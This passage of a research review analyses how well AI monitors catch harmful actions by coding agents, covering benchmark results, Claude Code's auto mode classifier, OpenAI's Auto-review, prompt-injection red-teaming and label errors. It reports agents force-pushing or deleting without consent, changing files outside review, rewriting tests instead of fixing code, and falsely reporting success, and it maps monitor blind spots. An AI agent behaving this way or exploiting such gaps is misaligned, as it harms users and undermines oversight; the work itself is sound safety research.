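| SpecGAP | Locating the code behind them | 0.305 | 0.309 | 0.501 |
| FeedbackTrace | Naming the decision | 0.460 | 0.513 | 0.480 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing a reference passage | 0.530 | 0.540 | 0.550 |

Sol beats Luna by 0.330 at understanding changes, by 0.206 at finding missing requirements, and by only 0.020 at naming the decision. These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem that strength helps most when the monitor can see the deciding fact and hardly at all when the fact comes later. Sun and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

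Much of the difference between the first two gains comes from the scoring. On SilentSwap, a task earns 1 point if the monitor describes all five changes correctly, 0.5 for four, and nothing for three or fewer. If the monitor gets each change right with probability $p$, independently, its expected score is

$$p^5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5p^4(1-p).$$

Luna's score then corresponds to getting about 65% of the changes right and Sol's to about 83%, a gain of 18 percentage points rather than 33. The SpecGAP score gives credit for each requirement, so the comparable gain is about 21 points, although that score also penalizes extra findings and isn't strictly a percentage. On this rough conversion, the stronger model's advantage was about as large when the document omitted the requirement as when it included it.

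The gains also come at different points in the model family. Terra is already almost as good as Sol at understanding SilentSwap changes, but barely better than Luna at finding missing requirements. On SilentSwap, Sol leads Luna by only 0.061 at locating the changed lines. A single effect of visible evidence would not easily produce this pattern.

Luna's weakness with very long text probably does not explain its poor SilentSwap result. OpenAI reports that Luna scored 41.3% and Terra 89.6% on a retrieval test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, but SilentSwap inputs average only about 23,000 tokens.

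### Why FeedbackTrace scores barely rise

With 100 sessions, each score for naming the decision has a standard error of roughly 0.04, which is too large to rank the three GPT-5.6 models. The choice of grader affects the score more than the choice among these models does. One grader gave Sol 0.535 and the other gave it 0.425.

Other models scored lower, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 0.258, so the test can distinguish a weak monitor from a better one. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which beat Sol at understanding SilentSwap changes, scored 0.420 and 0.443 on FeedbackTrace. Both ran at low reasoning effort while the other six monitors ran with reasoning off, so some reasoning did not obviously help here either.

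Missing context could explain part of this plateau, even though the researchers screened for it. They found the decision in the record by using the user's objection, which the monitors didn't have. The record might show that an agent renamed a function, added a dependency and skipped a slow test, but not which of these the user would object to.

Two safeguards limit the problem. The researchers dropped a session if they found another decision that also deserved the user's attention, and a second round of human review agreed with the reference in 93 of 100 sessions. But the reviewers in that round could read the objection, so their agreement shows only that the record and the objection together identify the decision.

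A separate yes-or-no test measured misses and false alarms directly. Monitors had to classify 100 FeedbackTrace sessions by whether they contained a decision worth raising, and 50 of them did.

| Monitor | Caught, original record | False alarms, original record | Caught, with graph | False alarms, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
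| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

On the original record, Luna flagged almost everything, and the other two monitors were only 10 percentage points more likely to flag a session that deserved it than one that didn't. With samples of this size, that is about one standard error from guessing. The same monitors did much better on the other two parts of the benchmark, where the difference was 32 to 54 points.

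Reorganizing the same sessions into a graph widened the gap to 28 points for Kimi K3 and 38 for GLM-5.3. Both monitors caught more and raised fewer false alarms, which a change of threshold would not produce. Since rearranging the sessions helped, they must already have contained at least some of the information needed to tell them apart.

### Rearranging the same evidence

Ordinary programs build the graph without calling a language model. They cut the record into small pieces, each with a pointer to its source, and group the pieces that belong to one activity. In code, a group contains a result together with the conditions and operations that produce it. In a session, it contains the user's request, the agent's actions and the agent's reply. The programs then arrange these groups by function or task and link the related ones. A monitor reading the cluster session in this form would find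 "cancel my job", the query and the delete command side by side, even if hours of other work separated them in the log.

On FeedbackTrace, the monitor receives the whole session at once in either form. The graph version adds no events, but it leaves out opening system text and user messages that no agent activity follows. Seven of the eight monitors were better at naming the decision with the graph version, and the average gain across all eight was about 0.05. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, from 0.378 to 0.480, while Terra fell by 0.005. The two graders agreed on the direction of the change for every model.

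The errors removed by these gains were avoidable with the original input, so they belong to the excess rather than the floor. The gains were largest outside the GPT-5.6 family, whose scores rose by at most 0.025. The GPT-5.6 models may have gained little because they already organize a session well, or because they fail for some other reason.

The benefit depends on how the evidence is arranged. Removing either the grouping by activity or the grouping by task, while keeping the same source evidence, lowered GLM-5.3's score for naming the decision by about 0.11. The full graph had raised that score by only 0.075 over plain chronological order, so this monitor did worse with a partly organized record than with a chronological one.

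Gains on the two repository parts are harder to interpret because the monitor chooses what to read within a fixed budget. The graph ranks files by how well they match the document and returns related functions together, so the monitor may read code it would otherwise never have opened. This changes the monitor's input even though the code was already in the repository.

Even so, the graph helped the models find the changed lines in SilentSwap but evidently did little to help them understand what the changes meant. Sol's score for locating the lines rose from 0.464 to 0.671 with the graph, while its score for understanding the changes stayed at 0.598. Terra's scores rose by 0.206 and 0.020 respectively. On SpecGAP, the graph did help with the harder part of the task, which is finding missing requirements. Terra's score for this rose from 0.275 to 0.392, and Sol's from 0.456 to 0.505.

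An existing method retrieves functions connected by calls but lacks the grouping and the links to the document. It mostly did worse than letting the monitor search the plain source code.

### Short and long sessions

Sun and colleagues also sorted the examples by length and averaged the results for Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. On the original FeedbackTrace records, the share of answers that cited at least one reference passage fell from 0.667 in the shortest third, where the median session had about 9,500 tokens, to 0.422 in the longest third, where it had about 86,000.

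Unlike Martin and Roger's experiment, this comparison uses different sessions at each length, and the longer ones may involve harder projects or less clear requests. Longer sessions also contain more passages, so a monitor that guesses is less likely to cite the right one. The difference of 0.245 could also be partly due to chance, since it is only around two standard errors with about 33 sessions in each group.

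The graph comparison is more informative because it uses the same sessions with and without the graph. In the longest group, the graph raised the average from 0.422 to 0.530, and all three monitors improved, so some of the errors on long sessions were avoidable. The remaining gap between long and short sessions could come from harder cases, length, or weaknesses that the graph doesn't address.

### Where the failures arose

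The paper's failure analysis may be the most direct count available of what causes errors in monitors of ordinary software work. For each reference answer that a monitor got wrong, the researchers checked what text had reached the monitor and assigned the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong: the monitor never opened a necessary file, it opened the file but the graph view left out the relevant passage, or it had the evidence and still failed.

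The analysis covers only three monitors and only runs that used the graph. These counts are based on one grader, GLM-5.2. For SilentSwap, they include failures to locate a change but not failures to understand it.

| Part | Monitor | Failures | File not opened | Passage not shown | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | GPT-5.6 Luna | 362 of 484 | 31 | 37 | 294 (81%) |
| SpecGAP | Kimi K3 | 258 of 484 | 31 | 31 | 196 (76%) |
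| SpecGAP | GLM-5.3 | 273 of 484 | 29 | 42 | 202 (74%) |
| SilentSwap | GPT-5.6 Luna | 221 of 500 | 19 | 32 | 170 (77%) |
| SilentSwap | Kimi K3 | 139 of 500 | 11 | 26 | 102 (73%) |
| SilentSwap | GLM-5.3 | 111 of 500 | 7 | 27 | 77 (69%) |
| FeedbackTrace | GPT-5.6 Luna | 59 of 100 | n/a | 0 | 59 (100%) |
| FeedbackTrace | Kimi K3 | 57 of 100 | n/a | 0 | 57 (100%) |
| FeedbackTrace | GLM-5.3 | 55 of 100 | n/a | 0 | 55 (100%) |

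In the two repository parts, the monitor had the reference evidence in about 76% of the failures. The second grader, Qwen3.7-Max, counted somewhat different failures but gave similar shares.

Missing evidence seems to account for a larger share of failures as monitors improve, though still a minority. On SpecGAP, Luna failed 68 times because evidence never reached it, and GLM-5.3, the stronger monitor, failed 71 times for that reason, while failures with the evidence in view fell from 294 to 202. On SilentSwap, failures with the evidence in view fell from 170 to 77, and failures from missing evidence fell from 51 to 34. The comparison is imperfect because the monitors come from different companies, and Luna ran without reasoning while GLM-5.3 used a little.

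An unopened file doesn't count as missing context, because the monitor could have read it. A passage that the graph view dropped is closer to missing context, though a different view of the same file would show it.

Sun and colleagues call the failures in the last column judgment failures, a label that is also a little too strong. Their check shows that the reference evidence was present but doesn't show that it was enough to single out the reference answer. A SpecGAP repository may have many undocumented behaviors besides the four or five that the researchers deleted from its document, and a monitor can pick a sensible one of those instead. The category also includes failures caused by poor presentation and grading mistakes. But assigning each failure to its earliest stage may undercount bad judgment, because a monitor that never received a passage might have misread it anyway.

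The 100% figure for FeedbackTrace is the weakest evidence about judgment. The reference evidence comes from the session by design, and the monitor receives all of the agent's messages and actions, so the first two kinds of failure were very unlikely. If the analysis counts anything short of a full match as a failure, the grader's scores imply that about 23 of Luna's 59 failures named part of the right decision. To find out how many of the rest a good reader could have avoided, someone would have to give people the same sessions with the objection hidden.

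## Reports on monitors in daily use

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the monitors in their own coding agents, and outside researchers have tested Anthropic's monitor. These results are closer to ordinary use than most benchmarks, but they contain less detail about individual errors. Each company also chose what to publish about its own product.

### What Claude Code's monitor reviews

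In Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor (Anthropic calls it a classifier) takes over most of the approvals that a user would otherwise give. The user's own rules come first and can allow or block an action outright. Read-only actions also skip the monitor, as do most edits inside the project, which users can inspect later through version control. The monitor reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and tasks delegated to subagents.

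Users' own rules can create gaps in a monitor's coverage. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, often one broad enough to allow any Python or Node program. Auto mode suspends rules that broad but keeps narrow ones, such as one allowing `npm test`. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't anticipate. An optional setting sends almost every shell command to the monitor but adds some delay.

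The monitor's prompt instructs it to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch for a force-push, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action, but a prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user withdraws it.

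Anthropic tested the monitor on real tool calls, real overeager actions and synthetic attempts to send out private data. The monitor missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions. Each came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor may miss those more often.

### Mistaking a user's words for consent

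In most of the individual misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but had wrongly treated something in the session as consent. In one example, it treated the user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as consent to a force-push. In another, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one.

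These can reasonably be called judgment errors. The monitor's input included the user's words, and its prompt included a rule against treating a general request as permission for a specific dangerous action. Anyone applying that rule would have blocked the force-push without knowing more about the user.

But the rule is only a substitute for knowing what the user wants. Suppose 100 users write "Clean up the PR", and 80 of them would be happy with a force-push. If their sessions look alike, even a better model could not tell these 80 from the other 20, as with the deletion requests without an owner's name. A monitor that follows the rule would prevent 20 unwanted force-pushes but also block 80 wanted ones.

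The two descriptions use different reference answers. Anthropic explains the misses by applying its rule, but the test cases partly record what particular employees objected to. To measure how much of the problem is missing context, Anthropic could collect many sessions with similar requests and check how often the users would have accepted the action. If nearly all of them would have refused it, the monitor could have decided the case from the wording of the request alone.

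Anthropic tried to fix these misses by changing the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm. One possible explanation is that users' messages don't show what they want, so a stricter standard would block many actions they wanted. Another is that the model can't apply the distinction reliably, in which case a stronger model should help. Anthropic has since made Sonnet 5 the monitor's default model, but the documentation gives no miss rate for it.

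The finding also rests on few cases. If it describes the 52 overeager actions, there were only about nine misses, so "most" could mean five. The monitor's first pass produces no written reasoning, so there is no record of whether it detected the danger in an action it let through. Anthropic doesn't explain how it classified those misses. Where the monitor did write its reasoning, the stated reason may not have determined the verdict, as the legal experiments by Sadhu and colleagues suggest.

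Blocking an action can also bring out the missing information, because the agent may then ask the user. Anthropic reports that a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If so, blocking the 80 wanted force-pushes in the example would lead to 80 retries or short questions, which may well be worth it to avoid 20 overwritten histories. A strict rule can therefore be sensible even if most users wanted the actions it blocks.

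### Clearly dangerous commands

In Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with an obviously dangerous command, so a dispute over consent is less likely to explain the monitor's errors. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behavior it measured. They refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The full breakdown can be calculated from Anthropic's counts of the cases where the testers and auto mode disagreed.

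| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the danger was clear from the command's text, missing context probably doesn't explain most of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. These commands may have been less blatant than the ones it blocked, since testers refused only 5% of them, compared with 15% of the blocked ones. Requiring approval from both the monitor and the tester would have stopped only six more commands than the monitor alone. The study did not measure false alarms, so the 89% doesn't show how well the monitor separates dangerous commands from harmless ones.

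Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment of each swap at random, which would help rule out the second explanation.

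The monitor's flat rate is consistent with Martin and Roger's results on long transcripts. A record of fifty prompts is probably much shorter than 800,000 tokens, especially since Claude Code's monitor doesn't read the tool results that fill much of a normal transcript.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so these percentages are not miss rates. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

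### Facts the monitor never receives

Without tool results, no reader can tell whether the agent looked up the identifier "job abc123" or invented it, which makes it a clearer example of missing context than "Clean up the PR". Anthropic accepts this loss of context to keep hostile text in tool results away from the monitor. Since the rules treat the agent's own choices as unauthorized, the missing context should cause more false alarms than misses. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks context about the user's infrastructure.

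A fact can also disappear after the user has supplied it. The monitor checks the transcript for prohibitions each time it reviews an action, but Claude Code shortens long transcripts. If this removes the message containing "don't push", a stronger model could not detect the prohibition either. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

Anthropic has since given the monitor some of the missing facts without showing it ordinary tool results. Claude Code now runs `git status` itself before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and gives the monitor the result. Users can also write a small program that adds a note for the monitor after a tool call. On the cluster, such a program could give the monitor the name of the job's owner.

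In a two-week exercise, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, including whether a repository was public, the state of its files, and rules for handling data. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

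This suggests that missing facts caused some of the misses. But the new data-handling rules may also have corrected misjudgments, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the exercise, so some of the gain could come from a stricter standard. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) identifies two difficult questions for companies that build monitors: what counts as a user's authorization, and how much a monitor should see. More context helps a monitor decide, but it also adds cost, delay and opportunities for hostile instructions.

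Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a monitor doesn't know what a program will do. In 102 tasks, a user asked an agent to run a tool that came with a project, and the tool would also delete or overwrite a file it should have left alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. With Claude Code's auto mode, running GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor in place of Anthropic's model, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Wu and colleagues then substituted their own monitor, which used the same model but also received a report of what the command had done in a trial run. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the share of harmless versions that the monitor blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

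The two monitors also had different prompts and saw different parts of the session. In a more controlled comparison outside Claude Code, Wu and colleagues changed only whether the monitor's input included the report. They also repeated the test with a weaker model.

| Monitor's model | Harm, no report | Harmless twins blocked, no report | Harm, with report | Harmless twins blocked, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
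| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.6% | 61.8% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Weaker model | 25.5% | 53.9% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Without the report, Luna's tasks ended in harm less often than the weaker model's, but Luna blocked more harmless twins by the same margin. Its extra strength apparently made it more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. With the report, Luna did much better than the weaker model at preventing harm and slightly better at avoiding false blocks. In this test, a stronger model helped little until the monitor had the deciding fact, and the weaker model often failed even with that fact.

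This is only one pair of models, and the benchmark is designed to hide the harm. The harm rate also depends partly on what the agent does, so it isn't a pure miss rate.

Reading the code helped less than observing its effects. When Luna predicted a command's effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the monitor still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Some of these false blocks may be judgment errors, since the code of a harmless script was available. A compiled program is harder to judge from its file, so the trial run supplied information that could not easily have been read there.

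### Ambiguous requests and actions that skip review

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests while auto mode was on. The requests were to delete old branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed policy used the ticket number, owner and environment to determine which targets the user had authorized.

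The request "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorized the agent to cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. The names differ by one letter, and the letter's meaning isn't given in the request. A monitor that can't see the job list would have difficulty telling the authorized cancellation from the unauthorized one.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were harmful under the policy. Auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81.0%. But the monitor reviewed only 160 of the 253 actions. The other 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review.

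| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the monitor | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Not reviewed | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |

The 51 unreviewed harmful actions are coverage gaps and account for 44% of the misses. A stronger monitor could not have prevented them. Almost all came from tasks that involved removing stored files. The test environment kept its list of stored files in the project directory, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a file, it edited the list instead. It was using the most convenient tool and wasn't trying to avoid review.

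The size of this gap depends on the test's design. A real cluster doesn't usually keep its job queue in a project file that the agent can edit. Ji and colleagues point out, though, that teams do manage servers and data pipelines through project files, so an ordinary edit can have consequences outside the project.

The monitor missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it reviewed, or 70.3%. It blocked 30% of the harmful actions and 32% of the harmless ones, so overall it was no better than chance at telling them apart, and a lower threshold would not obviously have helped. It may have done slightly better on job cancellations, where the reported counts imply that it blocked 15 of 30 harmful commands and 6 of 17 harmless ones, but that difference is only about one standard error.

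Ji and colleagues think the monitor judged commands by how broad they were. It rarely flagged a command that deleted a single branch belonging to someone else, but it scrutinized commands that deleted several at once. They argue that checking whether a particular target was authorized would require information about the environment that Anthropic's design withholds from the monitor. On this view, many of the 64 misses are missing-context errors.

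The results for different kinds of request only partly support missing context as the explanation. When the user named a single target, a reader could often have compared that name with the one in the command, yet the miss rate was 94.4%, compared with 77.6% for the broadest requests. Vaguer wording did not clearly raise the miss rate either. These figures are weak evidence against missing context, because they include the unreviewed edits and the mix of tasks differs between kinds of request.

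The monitor was stricter when a mistake could do more damage. In the high-impact environments, its miss rate was lower (74.7% versus 88.1%), but its false-alarm rate was higher (34.8% versus 9.2%). A monitor that can't tell which targets the user authorized should block more often when the stakes are higher, but one that just reacts to the word "prod" would behave the same way.

Neither 81.0% nor 70.3% is comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues put authorized and unauthorized targets side by side to make the decision hard, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which someone had noticed a problem. The 81.0% also includes actions that the monitor never received. And because the agent could attempt several actions per request, one difficult request could add several misses. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

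### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex sends a smaller share of actions to its monitor, called Auto-review, because most commands run inside a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from use within OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

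The sandbox limits what an unreviewed action can do, but an agent can still delete files in the project it is working on. Wu and colleagues note that most of the harms in their benchmarks would never reach Auto-review because they can happen inside the sandbox. Users can also write rules that let commands leave the sandbox without review, and OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command that begins with `python`.

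In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that Auto-review, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort, caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. These included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It also caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which hostile text in a file or web page redirects the agent, and 96.1% of runs in the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark. Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions does not show that it is better than Claude Code's monitor, which missed 17%, because the latter was tested on a different set of cases taken from real sessions.

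These rates also leave out harmful actions that never reach the monitor. If a quarter of the overeager actions in a deployment stayed inside the sandbox, a monitor that caught 90.3% of the rest would catch about 68% of the total, and a perfect monitor would catch 75%.

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test a whole system. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The attempts succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no review, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the successful attacks Auto-review had examined, so Auto-review could have missed them or never examined them. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which might do better.

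Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at working out what the user intended. If those models judged the same cases from the same input, some of the weaker models' errors about intent were avoidable. That would count against the view that mistakes about consent come entirely from what users leave unsaid. However, whoever writes a synthetic case decides what the user meant, and may put clearer signs of it into the session than a real user would. OpenAI also published no curve of error rates by model strength, so its statement doesn't show how much a stronger model helped or whether the improvement was leveling off.

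## Second looks at the cases counted as errors

Suppose that 2 of the 100 cases in a test have the wrong label. If a monitor disagrees with the labels on 20 cases, including those 2, label errors make up a tenth of its recorded errors. If a better monitor disagrees on only 4, including the same 2, they make up half. A perfect monitor would still have 2 recorded errors, and someone who saw only its score might attribute them to missing context.

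Wrong labels also make progress look smaller than it is. In this example, real errors fell ninefold, from 18 to 2, while recorded errors fell only fivefold.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked parts of 15 question-answering benchmarks on which leading models had almost stopped improving. On most of them, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' recorded failures. But on most of the corrected benchmarks, every model tested, all from early 2025 or before, still got at least one question wrong.

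Leaving aside a set of questions about images, Vendrow and colleagues corrected 26 wrong answers but removed 310 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, including one that asked about a curve without giving its equations. For a monitor, a case like this that can't be decided from the information given is a label error if the person who labeled it was guessing, but a missing-context error if that person knew something the monitor didn't.

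Safety labels are often disputable too. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agent behavior, dropped eight samples after people had labeled them, four because they lacked a clear user request and four because more than one label was defensible. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of a set of chat responses. If each response has one correct label, at least one model in a pair is wrong whenever they conflict, so their average error rate is at least half their conflict rate, or 5–10%.

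### Misses that researchers would have allowed

Auto-review's 99.3% catch rate on prompt injections covers only three kinds of attack: running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. In a footnote, Trębacz and colleagues report that the rate was 90.2% across all their categories, which also include destructive deletions and data tampering. They add that the monitor allowed the attacks it missed mainly because the cases were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

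The footnote gives no counts. If researchers would have allowed half of the missed cases and OpenAI removed those from the test, the miss rate would fall from 9.8% to about 5%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the researchers judged the cases before reading the monitor's reasons, which might have persuaded them. Some of the monitor's leniency could also come from recognizing a violation and then discounting it, as Apollo Research saw strong monitors do.

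Rechecking only the recorded errors can raise a monitor's score but never lower it, because it doesn't uncover cases where the monitor and the label were both wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used a fairer procedure to find recorded agent failures that were really faults in the benchmark. Two models from different companies independently labeled 150 runs and disagreed on 74. People then reviewed those 74 and a sample of 30 runs on which the models had agreed.

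Several monitors may also disagree with the same label. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested automated judges of whether phone agents had completed their tasks. At least four of the five judging methods got the same 48 runs wrong when they used GPT-5-mini, and 78 when they used a Qwen model. The two sets shared 22 runs, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

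Wang and colleagues suggest that these 22 runs are ambiguous. That is plausible, since pairs of human annotators agreed on only 88.4% of runs before discussing them, and the best judge matched the final labels on 90.9%. But in 17 of them, both models accepted a failed run, and the paper describes a weakness the models share, accepting a run because the screen looks right. Some of the 22 may therefore be judgment errors that both models make. It would help to know whether the annotators disagreed more often on these runs than on others.

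A monitor can also be marked wrong because its prompt didn't explain how the labelers decided. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked models to name the step at which a customer-service agent's run went wrong. In most of the failures, no step caused harm because the agent simply gave up, and the labelers marked the step where it gave up. A Mistral model matched 41% of the labels on one set of airline runs, and 85% when the prompt explained this convention, so many of its recorded errors there came from not knowing the convention. On a second set, the explanation raised its accuracy from 5% to 31%.

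### Test tampering that the labels left out

In a small pilot in 2026, a researcher had several models monitor Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 programming tasks. Eight runs were counted as harmful and, judging from the percentages, 12 as harmless. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 each caught 4 of the 8 harmful runs, but they also flagged 5 and 7 of the harmless ones (false-alarm rates of 42% and 58%).

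The researcher then read the monitors' explanations. Both monitors had flagged runs in which the agent rewrote the test file meant to check its work. Some of the tests were broken, and the agent had changed them instead of debugging its own code. The labels had no category for this behavior. Once the researcher counted it as harmful, both monitors' false-alarm rates fell almost to zero.

The correction also makes the monitors that flagged fewer runs look worse. DeepSeek V3 had caught 3 of the 8 harmful runs with no false alarms, so it seemed a reasonable alternative to Haiku. But if all 7 of the runs that Haiku had apparently flagged by mistake involved tampering, there were 15 harmful runs, of which Haiku caught 11 and DeepSeek V3 still only 3.

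Even the new label is open to dispute. A user whose tests are broken may want the agent to repair them, so whether the edit was tampering depends partly on what the user allowed.

The pilot had only 8 harmful runs, too few for a useful comparison of monitors with and without reasoning. DeepSeek V3 caught 3 of them (38%), and DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, caught 2 (25%).

### Labels from models that knew the answer

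The models that produced Apollo Research's reference scores, unlike the monitors, were given the failure each session contained. This makes them less likely to overlook it, but their scores could also depend on facts that the session doesn't show. For example, a model given the information that an inserted deletion was meant to destroy irreplaceable data may score it 9. A monitor that can't tell whether a backup exists might reasonably score it 6, and the difference would count as a three-point error.

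The reference models may also give too little weight to the rest of the session. Some of the real sessions that Apollo edited may already have contained genuine failures. A monitor that detected one would seem to score too high, much as the monitors in the pilot seemed to raise false alarms.

Judging models against other models is circular, which Apollo considers its most important caveat. If both the monitor and the reference models treat damage to internal systems as minor, the results won't show the shared error. A monitor without this bias would lose points for disagreeing with the reference models.

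In their own check, the researchers agreed with 99 of 100 reference scores. This suggests that bad labels are uncommon, but their true rate could still be as high as about 5%, even if those cases were a random sample that wasn't used to tune the reference process.

The researchers also accept some variation in the scores. For the unauthorized production run, they would allow a 7 instead of an 8. If a one-point range is typical, much of the best monitors' average error of about 0.9 points could be acceptable to them. Larger gaps, such as GPT-5.5's five-point error on the public website token, would still count as errors.

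### Simple classifiers that outperform model judges

A second look can also suggest that a monitor had enough information after all. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed, for example by telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. The main test used 9,876 customer-service runs for airlines, retailers and telecom companies, 616 of which ended in such a false report.

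Five language models judged whether the agent had completed the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an AUC of 0.64, when it read the conversation and tool results without the agent's closing message. Advani also trained simple classifiers on labeled runs, using the frequencies of words and two-word phrases, mainly in the closing message. One classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

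| Share of runs flagged for review | False reports found by the classifier | False reports found by the best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

On these figures, the classifier found about four to eight times as many false reports for the same amount of review. If word frequencies can separate false reports from true ones, the texts must differ in some usable way. Advani concludes that the judges failed to use information they had, partly because confident language skewed their judgments. Sonnet's AUC was only 0.58 when it was also given the closing message.

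However, the two columns come from different mixes of cases. The paper's precision figures imply that false reports made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the judge's. At that 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of all runs can find only about 22% of the false reports.

AUC doesn't depend on the mix, so it allows a fairer comparison. If 7% of runs are false reports and each detector's scores follow two normal curves of equal width, flagging 10% of runs would catch about 20% of the false reports at an AUC of 0.64. At the classifier's AUC of 0.83, it would catch about 45%, a little over twice as many. The reported 72% fits the AUC of 0.94 that the classifier reached when the same tasks could appear in both its training and test data.

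The labeling rule may also raise the classifier's score. Advani counted a failed run as a false report only if its closing message contained wording such as "successfully" or "has been" and didn't admit failure. Successful runs were counted with or without such wording. If 60% of them contained it, a detector that looked only for these phrases would reach an AUC of 0.70 without any evidence of what the agent had done. Advani's checks suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because a classifier that read everything except the closing message did almost as well as one that read only that message.

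A second test, on coding agents that use personal apps, compared false reports of success with honest admissions of failure. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 and the best judge only 0.54. But the agent had failed in both groups, so even a perfect judge of whether it had completed the task would score about 0.5. The classifier had learned to predict what the agent would report rather than whether it had completed the task. The gap in scores is therefore less informative about the judges than it seems.

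The best evidence of poor judgment comes from a test that gave the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent was supposed to take. A careful reader could often compare that list with the agent's tool calls. But Sonnet's AUC rose only from 0.58 to 0.63, and with about 200 runs in the comparison, even that gain could be chance. GPT-4o improved slightly and Llama 3.3 not at all. These are all older models, and a current one might use the specification better.

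### What a detector can learn without understanding the run

A classifier may also do well by learning patterns that have little to do with whether the agent is telling the truth. Telecom runs made up 44% of the successes in Advani's data but only 2% of the false reports. A detector that only recognized telecom conversations would reach an AUC of about 0.71 on the pooled data. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.70, not much better than the best judge.

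Naagarajan and Streif found similar shortcuts in 660 airline and retail runs from an earlier version of the same benchmark. The number of steps alone detected failed runs with an AUC of 0.72, and transcript length alone with an AUC of 0.64. But transcript length worked only for airline runs, where failing agents worked longer before giving up (AUC 0.74). Failed retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and the AUC there was 0.46.

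Wording was also an unreliable signal. One detector flagged runs whose text differed from that of successful runs, but its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when a different model played the customer.

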